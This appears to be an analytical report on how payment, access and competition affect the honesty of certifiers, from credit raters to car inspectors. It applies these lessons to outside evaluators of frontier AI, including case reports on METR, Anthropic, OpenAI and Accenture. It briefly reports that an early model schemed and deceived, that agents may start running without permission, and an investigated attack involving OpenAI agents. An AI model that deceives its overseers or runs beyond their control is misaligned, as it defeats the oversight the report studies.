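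Keser, Özgümüs and colleagues (2017), in *An experimental investigation of rating-market regulation*, tested upfront fees, automatic publication and a penalty for false ratings. The first two rules are much like the remedy for ratings shopping in Bolton and colleagues' model. Under all three rules, a purely selfish agency would always tell the truth, and an issuer who knew this would never pay for a rating. In the laboratory, issuers often did pay, and agencies often gave up money to return the favour with good ratings that were untrue. An AI evaluator that charges nothing could feel a similar obligation to a developer that has given it generous access.

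The laboratory evidence on competition is more encouraging than the theory. In Strausz's model, sharing the market makes each certifier easier to bribe, but Rabanal and Rud (2018), in *Does Competition Affect Truth Telling?*, found that competition between rating agencies made false reports significantly less likely. Competition probably helps only when someone rewards accuracy, though. Under Gujarat's old system, dozens of audit firms competed, mainly on price, and false reports were widespread.

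### Applying the results to AI evaluators

None of these experiments involved AI evaluators, and the Gujarat auditors had a much simpler job. The legal limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and an engineer could measure the same chimney by the same method ten days later. Evaluators of frontier models often have neither an agreed quantity to measure nor a legal limit. If two teams disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, one of them may be captured, or they may have tested the model in different ways.

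Repeat checks would still catch some errors. A second team with the same access could rerun a fixed set of hacking tasks and find a false score. It would be less likely to notice that the first team had chosen not to run a test or had read a risk report too generously. Bonuses for accuracy are harder still to copy. Without a known correct answer, the payer could reward only agreement between teams, and evaluators would learn to write what they expected the other team to write.

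One way around this is to create a case where the true answer is known. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract by Rahman in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes the thing being inspected and checks whether the inspector reports the change. In Gujarat, repeat checks served the same purpose. For AI, someone could plant a known flaw in a copy of a model and compare how often evaluators find and report it depending on who pays them. The flaw would have to resemble a real one, and the developer would have to help plant it and keep it secret.

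Random assignment also looks harder with so few qualified evaluators and so few developers. An evaluator may need months to learn how a company trains and monitors its models, and assigning a new one every year would mean repeating that work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. That would preserve the main benefit of random assignment, as long as the developer could not end the assignment early.

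Even accurate reports might not change behavior much. Factories in Gujarat cut pollution when the regulator was likely to punish them severely, but those slightly over the limit mostly did not. About three in ten factories in the study filed no audit in a given year, although the state could legally close them for failing to file, and assigning auditors at random did not increase filing. The White House accord has no comparable penalties, so any pressure on a developer with a bad report would have to come from its customers, its insurers or the prospect of a future law.

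## Evidence from credit ratings, inspections and product labels

Few regulators would let researchers assign certifiers at random, as Gujarat's did, so most evidence on real certifiers comes from natural experiments. In a natural experiment, an event changes conditions for one group of certifiers or products but not for another, and researchers compare the two. These studies cover far more cases than an experiment can, but they give weaker evidence of cause, because researchers can't be sure the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

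### When S&P began charging issuers

Credit rating agencies used to earn their money from investors' subscriptions. Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings.

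Jiang and colleagues report that S&P's ratings rose modestly, by about a fifth of a rating category on average. This cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A change in S&P's general standards would probably have raised other ratings too, so this pattern suggests that the issuers' payments influenced the ratings.

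*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) offers another explanation for the same episode. A contract with the issuer may give an agency private information, so some of the higher ratings may have been deserved. Bonsall found that more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later, and that these agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to investor-paid ones. Both explanations could be partly right. An agency that learned more about a financially weak company might have good reason to raise its rating, but it is less clear why agencies would find good news mainly where fees were high.

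Credit rating agencies that are paid by issuers usually also get private information from them. A donor-funded AI evaluator with deep access gets private information without being paid by the developer, so it could in principle have the advantage Bonsall describes without the bias that Jiang and colleagues found. It would still have to worry about losing access.

### A rival that investors paid

Xia (2014) tested whether competition from Egan-Jones, a smaller rating agency that charges investors, made S&P, which charges issuers, more careful. The study compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. According to the CFA Institute's summary (2014), the sample covered 588 companies between 1999 and 2011, and S&P's ratings became about three times more responsive to changes in credit risk. Investors also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades. S&P seems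 to have responded only where Egan-Jones had given the lower rating, which is where S&P would look worst if the company defaulted.

Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have chosen those whose risks were becoming easier to see. Xia ran three further tests of causation, and a general improvement in information would not easily explain the one-sided response. The companies may also have become more candid. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company, especially where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings.

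Investor-paid ratings are not necessarily better than issuer-paid ones. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with two issuer-paid agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. People who use ratings can also want them to be favorable. Regulations let some investors hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which such investors would like to hold. Similarly, a business that has already decided to use a cheap AI model might welcome a lenient report that satisfies its insurer.

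A rating agency can face pressure from its shareholders as well as from the companies that pay its fees. Between 2001 and 2010, the investment firms Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P did to companies in which the two firms had important investments, and that the difference was greater when the investments were large or long-standing. An evaluator that refuses developers' fees could face a similar conflict of interest if its donors owned shares in a developer.

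Familiarity may also inflate ratings. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. Investors apparently noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds. This is better evidence for the worry about embedded evaluators than laboratory experiments involving a few minutes of small talk. However, companies that received harsh ratings may have ended the relationship early, so the companies that stayed may be mostly those that were rated generously from the start.

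### More certifiers and lower standards

In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studies how S&P and Moody's responded to the growth of Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, and the paper uses these differences to study the effect of competition.

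As Fitch gained market share, its competitors' ratings became more generous and less informative. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had an S&P rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time, the figure was one in nine. Ratings also explained less of the variation in bond yields. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as investment grade, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share.

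Fitch did not choose its industries at random, so Becker and Milbourn looked for other explanations. Fitch's growth was not clearly related to demand for credit or to profits. Accounting figures predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew, so it does not seem to have expanded where defaults were harder to predict. Ratings shopping is also an unlikely cause, because S&P and Moody's rate nearly all taxable American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation protects. Competition makes honesty harder to sustain in Strausz's model for the same reason.

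This finding is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used the same measure of competition and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after correcting for unobserved differences between industries. For government bonds, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share between 2000 and 2016, but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share.

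The evidence from car inspections is stronger. New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions, and most of them also do repairs, so a garage that fails a car may lose a customer. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so with each new rival, garages passed about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had roughly three times this effect.

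Two comparisons make it likely that competition for customers caused the higher pass rates. First, some garages test only the vehicles of a particular fleet, such as a city's police cars, so they have no customers to lose to competitors. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Second, cheating was easier on older cars. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes, but this also resets the car's self-checks, and the testing equipment detects when too many are incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one for newer cars. Local competition raised the pass rate for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones, a difference that is hard to explain without cheating.

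New garages responded more strongly to nearby rivals than established garages did. The state fixed the price of a test, so new garages could not attract customers by charging less. Within a year, 40% of them had stopped testing. A new AI evaluator that needs its first few clients might face the same pressure.

### Competing for trust and competing for custom

Lizzeri's argument depends on buyers caring which certifier a seller chose. New York drivers who need an emissions test face no such buyers. The state accepts a pass from any licensed garage, so drivers gain nothing by choosing a strict one. A lenient garage can save them money, because a driver whose car fails may have to spend more than $450 on repairs to qualify for a one-year exemption. People who breathe the exhaust would prefer strict tests, but they don't choose the garage.

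Certifiers compete for customers when the inspected party chooses among them and every certificate counts the same, but they compete for trust when readers can tell certifiers apart and reward the accurate ones. Stock analysts are closer to competing for trust, because the institutional investors who use their recommendations pay them indirectly and their short-term predictions soon prove right or wrong. Becker and Milbourn cite research by Hong and Kacperczyk in which competition among analysts had good effects. S&P seems to have become more lenient as Fitch competed for its issuers, and more careful when Egan-Jones sold its own ratings to investors.

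The effect of adding a certifier may also depend on how many there already are. Becker and Milbourn also mention a study of insurance companies' ratings, which became more informative when S&P entered a market where A.M. Best had been the only rater. That fits Barnett's view that a dominant certifier lets its quality slip. A second evaluator may therefore help, even if a sixth would only add to the pressure for leniency.

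For frontier AI, the number of evaluators probably matters less than whether anyone values a strict evaluator's report more than a lenient one's. If any auditor would satisfy a developer's promise to hire an "independent external auditor", the developer, much like a New York driver choosing an inspection station, has little reason to pick a strict one. That would change if an insurer or government customer accepted reports only from strict evaluators.

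### What certifiers keep to themselves

The theory predicts that certifiers will hide failures when sellers choose the certifier, and Farhi and colleagues found many that do. Lenders, employers, universities, underwriters of new securities and certifiers of organic food usually do not reveal whom they rejected. In most of the examples, the seller chooses the certifier, though state licensing and professional exams are exceptions. The examples are not a random sample, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it.

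Some arrangements hide a bad result by keeping it from becoming official. A company that dislikes a proposed credit rating may pay the agency a "break-up fee", and the agency then does not publish it. Rating agencies have also sold advice on the likely rating, so that a client could choose not to request one. Universities and partnerships often warn junior colleagues that they are unlikely to be promoted, which lets them resign before a formal decision.

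A developer gets similar protection from the right to leave an evaluation without outsiders being told. An informal pilot could serve the same purpose if the developer decided only afterwards whether it counted as an evaluation. A count of published reports would miss failures hidden in either way.

### Energy Star and EnergyGuide

American refrigerators can carry two energy labels, which differ almost as the theory of coarse grades would require. Since 1979 the government has required manufacturers to display the yellow EnergyGuide label, which gives a model's yearly electricity use and estimated running cost. Energy Star, which dates from 1992, is voluntary and shows only that a model beat a set standard.

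*Coarse Grades* counts 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries, and only 5 of them give exact or finely divided grades. All five compulsory labels it counts give such grades. The paper's model predicts this difference, but five compulsory labels is a very small sample, and Harbaugh and Rasmusen accept that governments may be more willing to make a label compulsory when quality is easy to measure.

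Energy Star fits the model poorly. Manufacturers already had to measure electricity use for the compulsory label, and for most of the programme's history they could earn an Energy Star by sending the government a list of qualifying products. Houde (2022) points out in *Bunching with the Stars* that this cost them essentially nothing. Exact scores would therefore have kept out almost no manufacturers. The government said it used a pass mark because shoppers needed something simple.

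The pass mark clearly affected what manufacturers built. Until 2004 a refrigerator had to use 10% less electricity than the legal maximum for its type to earn an Energy Star. The requirement rose to 15% in 2004 and 20% in 2008. Houde found that models clustered at the legal maximum and at the Energy Star requirement, and that few exceeded that requirement unless the government had announced a stricter one. When it did, usually a year ahead, manufacturers introduced models that met the new requirement and later dropped those that had lost the star. Sellers in Xiao's model behave the same way.

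Manufacturers reported their own figures, so some of the crowding could come from flattering measurements, like the Gujarat readings just under the limit. But they also changed their product lines, so much of it was probably real. In 2010, after government investigators found the programme too lenient, it began to require independent tests for some products, and manufacturers objected to the burden.

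Refrigerators with the Energy Star label sold for 1% to 6% more, but it is less clear whether the label helped shoppers. In *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, Houde (2018) used sales records from a large retailer to infer what buyers paid attention to. Some valued the star at far more than the electricity it would save them. Others ignored it and responded to local electricity costs, and many ignored energy use altogether. Houde estimates that buyers would have been a few dollars better off without the star if manufacturers had sold the same products. The star helped some people who would otherwise have ignored energy use, but led others to stop looking at the more accurate label beside it.

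A coarse grade can be informative even when the details behind it are already public. In 1909 John Moody published letter grades for most listed American railroad bonds. No regulation depended on the grades, and public information largely explained them. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when a bond's grade was lower than its market price implied, investors began to demand a higher yield. They could have worked out much of what the grades told them but evidently had not. Readers of a developer's long risk report are in a similar position.

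### Letter grades in restaurant windows

In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants coarse letter grades for hygiene, based on inspections they cannot refuse. A restaurant that scored 90 or more out of 100 got an A to display in its window, one in the 80s got a B, and one in the 70s got a C. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores then rose, customers responded more to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

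The evidence that restaurant grades reduced illness has not held up. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader pointed out that a record salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, which made the following years look healthier by comparison. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same improvement. Without evidence that illness fell because of the grades, higher scores could mean either cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. An AI developer's rising scores on a published safety test would be just as ambiguous unless someone also tracked the harm the test was meant to predict.

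### Where frontier AI differs from these markets

Bennett and colleagues could detect a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point because they had 28 million tests. Suppose evaluators paid by developers passed 90% of models and evaluators paid by donors would have passed 80% of the same ones. A researcher would need about 200 independent evaluations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even a difference this large by conventional statistical standards. With only a handful of frontier developers, collecting that many could take many years, and by then the models and the tests would have changed.

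Bonds also default often enough for researchers to check whether ratings were right, though Becker and Milbourn note that this feedback is slow because a company may not have to repay a bond for ten or twenty years. Nobody wants to wait for the worst dangers from AI to materialize to learn whether an evaluator was right. Smaller incidents can show that an evaluator missed something, but a year without incidents is only weak evidence that its verdicts were sound.

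Frontier AI evaluation also lacks the repetition found in car inspections and product labeling. A garage performs the same test on thousands of cars and sees many of them again the next year, and manufacturers sell the same refrigerator to thousands of households. An evaluator may work with the same developer repeatedly, but each new model can have abilities that the last one lacked, so an accurate evaluation of one model is only limited evidence that the evaluator will be right about the next.

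The study of S&P's switch suggests a way around some of these problems. Jiang and colleagues were able to find a bias without data on defaults by comparing two agencies' ratings of the same bond before and after one agency changed who paid it. A similar comparison would be possible if two evaluators with different sources of income regularly examined the same AI models and published their verdicts, and one evaluator's funding then changed. It would work only if both evaluators had comparable access and neither developers nor evaluators could withhold unwelcome results.

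## Case report on a donor-funded evaluator, METR

METR takes no fees from the companies whose models it evaluates. If developers influence its reports, they must do so in other ways, most obviously by granting or withholding access. METR's record alone can't show what a paid evaluator would have written about the same models. But METR has published a good deal about its terms, so outsiders can check whether those terms lead to the hidden failures and thin reports that the theory predicts.

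### Money and free tokens

Donors provide most of METR's income. The donors it lists include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A contract to advise the European AI Office brings in a small amount. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

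METR cannot accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. That rule doesn't cover a developer's investors, whose donations could create the kind of conflict of interest that Moody's had with its large shareholders. METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest it can't remove.

Developers give METR free use of their models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of free credits. That is about 0.6% of the money METR had just raised, so it could have bought the credits itself. METR also gets free use of models for research and engineering, which makes the whole subsidy larger, but it can't use this subsidy to pay salaries. Developers therefore have little financial influence over METR. They have more influence through access, because no donor can buy METR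 a look at an unreleased model or a company's training records.

### A silent exit

In February and March 2026, METR examined the risk that AI agents working inside developers would start running on their own without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and other non-public information. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided what non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote one public report on all four, which the companies could not veto. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy.

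But each company could leave at any time before it approved the release of its information, and outsiders would not learn that it had taken part. By then it could have read its private report. A debt issuer has the same advantage when a rating agency shows it a proposed rating before it decides whether to publish. If six companies had joined and two had left after reading bad reports, the public report would still have named four participants. There is no sign that this happened, but outsiders would not be able to tell if it had.

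METR's security rules are meant to protect developers' secrets, but they also make it unlikely that news of an abandoned evaluation would leak. In *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026) explains that for its most sensitive work, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use a codename for it.

METR's reason for offering the silent exit resembles Farhi and colleagues' explanation of hidden rejections. METR said its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. An evaluator that named every company that backed out would presumably have had more trouble recruiting them.

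Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were left out without a note. A reader who finds nothing about a particular company's safeguards therefore can't tell whether METR had nothing to report or the company redacted the information.

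METR also acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful evaluator should leave out claims it can't defend. The omissions matter only if METR would have kept equally weak claims that flattered a company, and outsiders can't check whether it would have.

METR's efforts to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies probably harmed the public more. A single verdict on four companies is a very coarse grade, and it gives each company little reason to improve. If outsiders judge all four by their average, a company that raises its own safety by 0.4 raises the average by only 0.1. *Coarse Grades* would justify this pooling if some companies would otherwise have refused to take part. That is plausible, since METR thought it also had to offer a silent exit.

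### Six days at OpenAI

In August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days on site, rather than the two OpenAI had originally planned. OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data because the data they first received were too limited.

OpenAI set most of the limits on the investigation. The investigators could study only the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July and had seven questions to answer. According to flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role*, a critical blog post, OpenAI added one of the questions and chose the 285 transcripts the investigators used on their first two visits. They received the full set only on the third visit. They could not use the main model involved in the attack, though OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI also had the right to redact the report.

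In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, a seller privately picks the test that suits him. OpenAI had similar power because it chose the dates and the questions, so it could have steered the investigation away from its worst problems. Critics objected that the questions left out how the behaviour arose and whether it was part of a wider pattern. But METR disclosed the main limits of the investigation, so a careful reader can allow for them, unlike buyers in the model. OpenAI's invitations to return also count in its favour, because a company that wanted only to say it had been investigated could have stopped after two days.

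The attack was already public when METR got involved. Refusing an outside investigation hurts a developer more when everyone knows there is something to investigate, so OpenAI had a strong reason to let METR investigate, but much less reason to let it examine whatever it wanted.

### The November redactions

METR had far more time for its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. That is about 28 weeks of work for one person, which gives some idea of how much scarce expert time a thorough assessment takes.

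Anthropic widened METR's access while this work was under way. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

Anthropic could, however, redact any non-public information from the November report. Under an approach to transparency that METR had published on 14 October, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and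 could not discuss.

Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A company has a commercial reason to keep such information from its rivals, and if it believes, as Amodei does, that AI is advancing too fast, it also has a safety reason. Either reason would lead it to remove the same passages, so outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. The right to redact anything non-public looks broader than the one Amodei described in September.

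The number of redactions is a poor measure of a developer's influence, though. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review of its claims about misalignment, a stronger right than redaction, but it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change any conclusion. They had read a single document, whereas the November team had seen details of how Anthropic trains its models. An evaluator that sees more secrets will have more of them redacted, even if the developer is no more controlling.

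The November report discloses little, as the theory predicts, but Lizzeri's explanation doesn't fit, because METR has no fee to maximise and wanted to publish its evidence. Anthropic stood to lose from disclosure of the detail, and *Coarse Grades* predicts that an evaluator who needs a seller's cooperation will publish less when the seller loses more by taking part. Without a right to redact, Anthropic would probably have shown METR less, and the public might have had neither the evidence nor the conclusions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took much the same view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report, and he suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest.

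Mowshowitz also thought METR was implying that the hidden evidence supports rapid progress more strongly than the published evidence does. But METR was unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, so outsiders can't tell from the redactions whether to expect faster or slower progress than METR's published estimate.

### What a notice of redaction tells readers

If an evaluator has the right to disclose that a report was redacted, the absence of a reported problem regains some of its value as evidence that the evaluator found none. Suppose an evaluator completes 100 assessments and finds a serious problem in 40. Developers redact the problem from half of those 40 reports and harmless trade secrets from 12 of the 60 clean ones.

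If the evaluator can't mention redactions, the public sees 20 reports that describe a problem and 80 that don't. But 20 of those 80 omit a problem that the assessment found. A reader who sees no problem in a report should therefore think there is a 25% chance that the assessment found one.

Now suppose the evaluator can say whether the developer removed anything. The 48 reports without redactions hide no problem. The other 32 carry a notice, and 20 of them hide a problem, so the chance that a report with a notice hides one rises to 62.5%. In Dye's model, sellers with bad news hide among sellers who have nothing to show. The notice leaves fewer harmless reports among which a developer can hide a bad one, so the developer gains less by redacting a problem and should do it less often.

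The notice loses its value if developers redact something from every report. If they remove trade secrets from all 60 clean reports, every report that describes no problem carries a notice, and the chance is 25% again. Deep access makes this likely, because almost any thorough report on how a company trains its models will include something the company wants to keep from rivals.

METR's right to say whether its findings depended on the missing material helps with this. Suppose trade secrets affect the findings in only 6 of the 60 clean reports. Then 26 reports carry a notice that something important is missing, and 20 of those, or 77%, have a hidden problem. The remaining 54 are clean. This requires METR to judge honestly what was important, and it made the same kind of judgement in the spring pilot.

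In November the missing evidence was important, and METR said so. METR's ability to still publish its conclusions helped readers most, because they didn't have to guess whether the redactions hid a worse verdict, though they had to take the verdict largely on trust. METR also put the notice at the top of the report, which helps readers who aren't suspicious enough when information is left out.

A notice of redaction only works if a report is published. For readers to learn anything from a missing report, the evaluator would have to be free to announce that it had started work and that the developer had left, but the silent exit ruled this out.

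### Criticism of embedded evaluators

Donor funding doesn't address the social ties that the critics in Curi's article complained of or the cultural capture that Edwards feared. flyingpenguin treats embedding investigators in a company as a conflict of interest in itself, and likens METR's investigators to a Boeing lobbyist wearing the badge of the agency that investigates plane crashes. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Boeing pays its lobbyists and developers don't pay METR. But investigators who depend on a company for desks, data and future invitations have some reason to stay on good terms with it.

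A reader of the *Frontier Risk Report* commented that the evaluator needs its relationship with the company more than the company needs the evaluator. That was probably true in the spring of 2026. Since then, the White House accord has made it harder for a developer to refuse every evaluator, but a developer can still refuse METR and hire another one.

METR concedes part of this, saying that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose. It also stood by its conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, argues that the best protection is to publish the evidence. If evaluators show what they relied on and how they analysed it, Cotra writes, outsiders can tell which of them are competent and hard-hitting, and companies will find it much harder to get away with using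 overly friendly ones. Cotra thought the OpenAI investigation got fairly close to this ideal, although METR did not publish its prompts or code. The November assessment was much further from it, because outsiders can't judge how well METR interpreted evidence they haven't seen.

Anthropic says that evaluators can examine what the public cannot and then share their evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition. The operational condition is harder to meet, because the team uses Anthropic's hardware, offices and tokens and would have to stop this work if Anthropic withdrew them.

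### Has access made METR lenient?

If access works like a fee, METR should be most lenient with Anthropic, which has given it access most often. Between October 2025 and early November 2026, METR published about eight pieces of work on Anthropic alone and four on OpenAI alone, counting those in its list of updates and the two investigations described above. If each piece represents equally valuable access, Anthropic supplies two-thirds of that access. By the calculation used earlier for paid evaluators, METR would then gain from giving Anthropic a false pass unless the chance of exposure were above two-thirds.

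METR's verdicts don't suggest that it has given in to this pressure. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared elsewhere.

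METR also published two versions of that review, one of Anthropic's report as METR first received it and one that took into account the corrections Anthropic planned to make. If it had published only the later version, the public might never have learned what Anthropic got wrong. Journals usually do the equivalent by publishing the corrected paper without the referees' complaints about the draft. An evaluator can therefore help a developer fix its mistakes without hiding them from the public, if its agreement allows it to publish both versions of its review.

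In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both reviews criticised Anthropic's reasoning but accepted its reassuring conclusion. An honest evaluator that thought the risk was low would write such reviews, but so might a cautious one that limited its criticism to points that would do Anthropic little harm. Telling them apart would require a case in which the evidence clearly called for a verdict that would seriously harm Anthropic, such as a finding that it should withdraw a model.

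Donors who fear AI could also push METR the other way, toward alarming results. Its agreement that the risks were low is some evidence against this, as is the surprise inside METR at its November estimate, which put Anthropic's rate of model improvement at about twice what it had been. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Donors' wishes do not easily explain a result that METR's own researchers did not expect, though donors may still influence which questions METR studies.

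## Case reports on evaluators paid by developers and by governments

### Accenture at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, the company announced that the first would come from Accenture. Faculty, an AI firm that Accenture bought in 2026, leads the work. Its staff will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

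Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet. The AI Safety Fund, cited in Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, is a loose precedent for a pooled fund. A separate body, the Meridian Institute, initially ran it. But a pool protects evaluators only if the developer also loses the power to choose among them. In Gujarat, the researchers introduced pooled funding and removed that power at the same time.

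The fee alone gives Anthropic little leverage over Accenture. The $1 billion is an investment in capacity, and not all of it need go to Accenture. If it did, it would come to $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Suppose failing a model would cost Accenture that income, and exposure of a false pass would cost it 1% of its total revenue. Accenture would then expect to lose less by reporting honestly if the chance of exposure were above about 30%.

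Accenture's other business with Anthropic gives it more to lose from an honest bad verdict. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and a joint product to help companies adopt its coding tool, Claude Code. Accenture's own use of that tool was to be Anthropic's largest deployment. If Claude-related work brought in 2% of Accenture's revenue and a bad verdict ended it, honesty would cost Accenture more than certain exposure would in the example above. Accenture would lose some of this work even if Anthropic didn't retaliate, because clients who read a damning report on Claude would buy less help installing it.

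Accenture also has some power over Anthropic, because suppliers are reluctant to offend large customers. That may make Accenture harder to dismiss than a small specialist, but it doesn't give Accenture a reason to publish bad news.

On the day of the announcement, an association of evaluators released an open letter with conditions that Accenture does not appear to meet. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. It allows a fee, so long as payment never depends on the findings and the evaluator can count on its funding after an unwelcome report. The signatories thus regard consulting as a worse conflict than the fee, much as American law did when it separated auditing from consulting after Enron. The rule may still be right even though some signatories work for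 evaluators that compete with consultancies and would gain from it.

The terms of publication are less clear than the terms of payment. Amodei had said embedded evaluators could publish, subject to redaction. When Anthropic announced the Accenture agreement, it said many details were still open and no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report. A month later, Anthropic said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also said it was in early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

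### Specialists who test for several developers

Most outside testing before 2026 involved smaller organisations. Apollo Research, which was initially funded by donations, studies whether models deceive the people in charge of them. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. Irregular, a commercial firm that raised $80 million from investors in 2025, tests models' hacking ability. All three have worked for more than one developer.

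In November 2025, OpenAI said that it offers every outside assessor payment, either in money or in free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors, including METR, decline the money. OpenAI also reviews assessors' drafts for confidential material and factual errors before publication. Individual fees are seldom public, so outsiders usually can't work out how much an evaluator would lose by offending a client.

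The results usually appear in a system card, which the developer writes and publishes with a new model. The developer decides how much space to give each outside test, but system cards do sometimes include unfavorable findings. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic said it had since largely fixed an underlying fault. The disclosure was less damaging because the advice concerned a version that customers would never use. A developer has much less reason to publish the same advice about the model it is about to sell.

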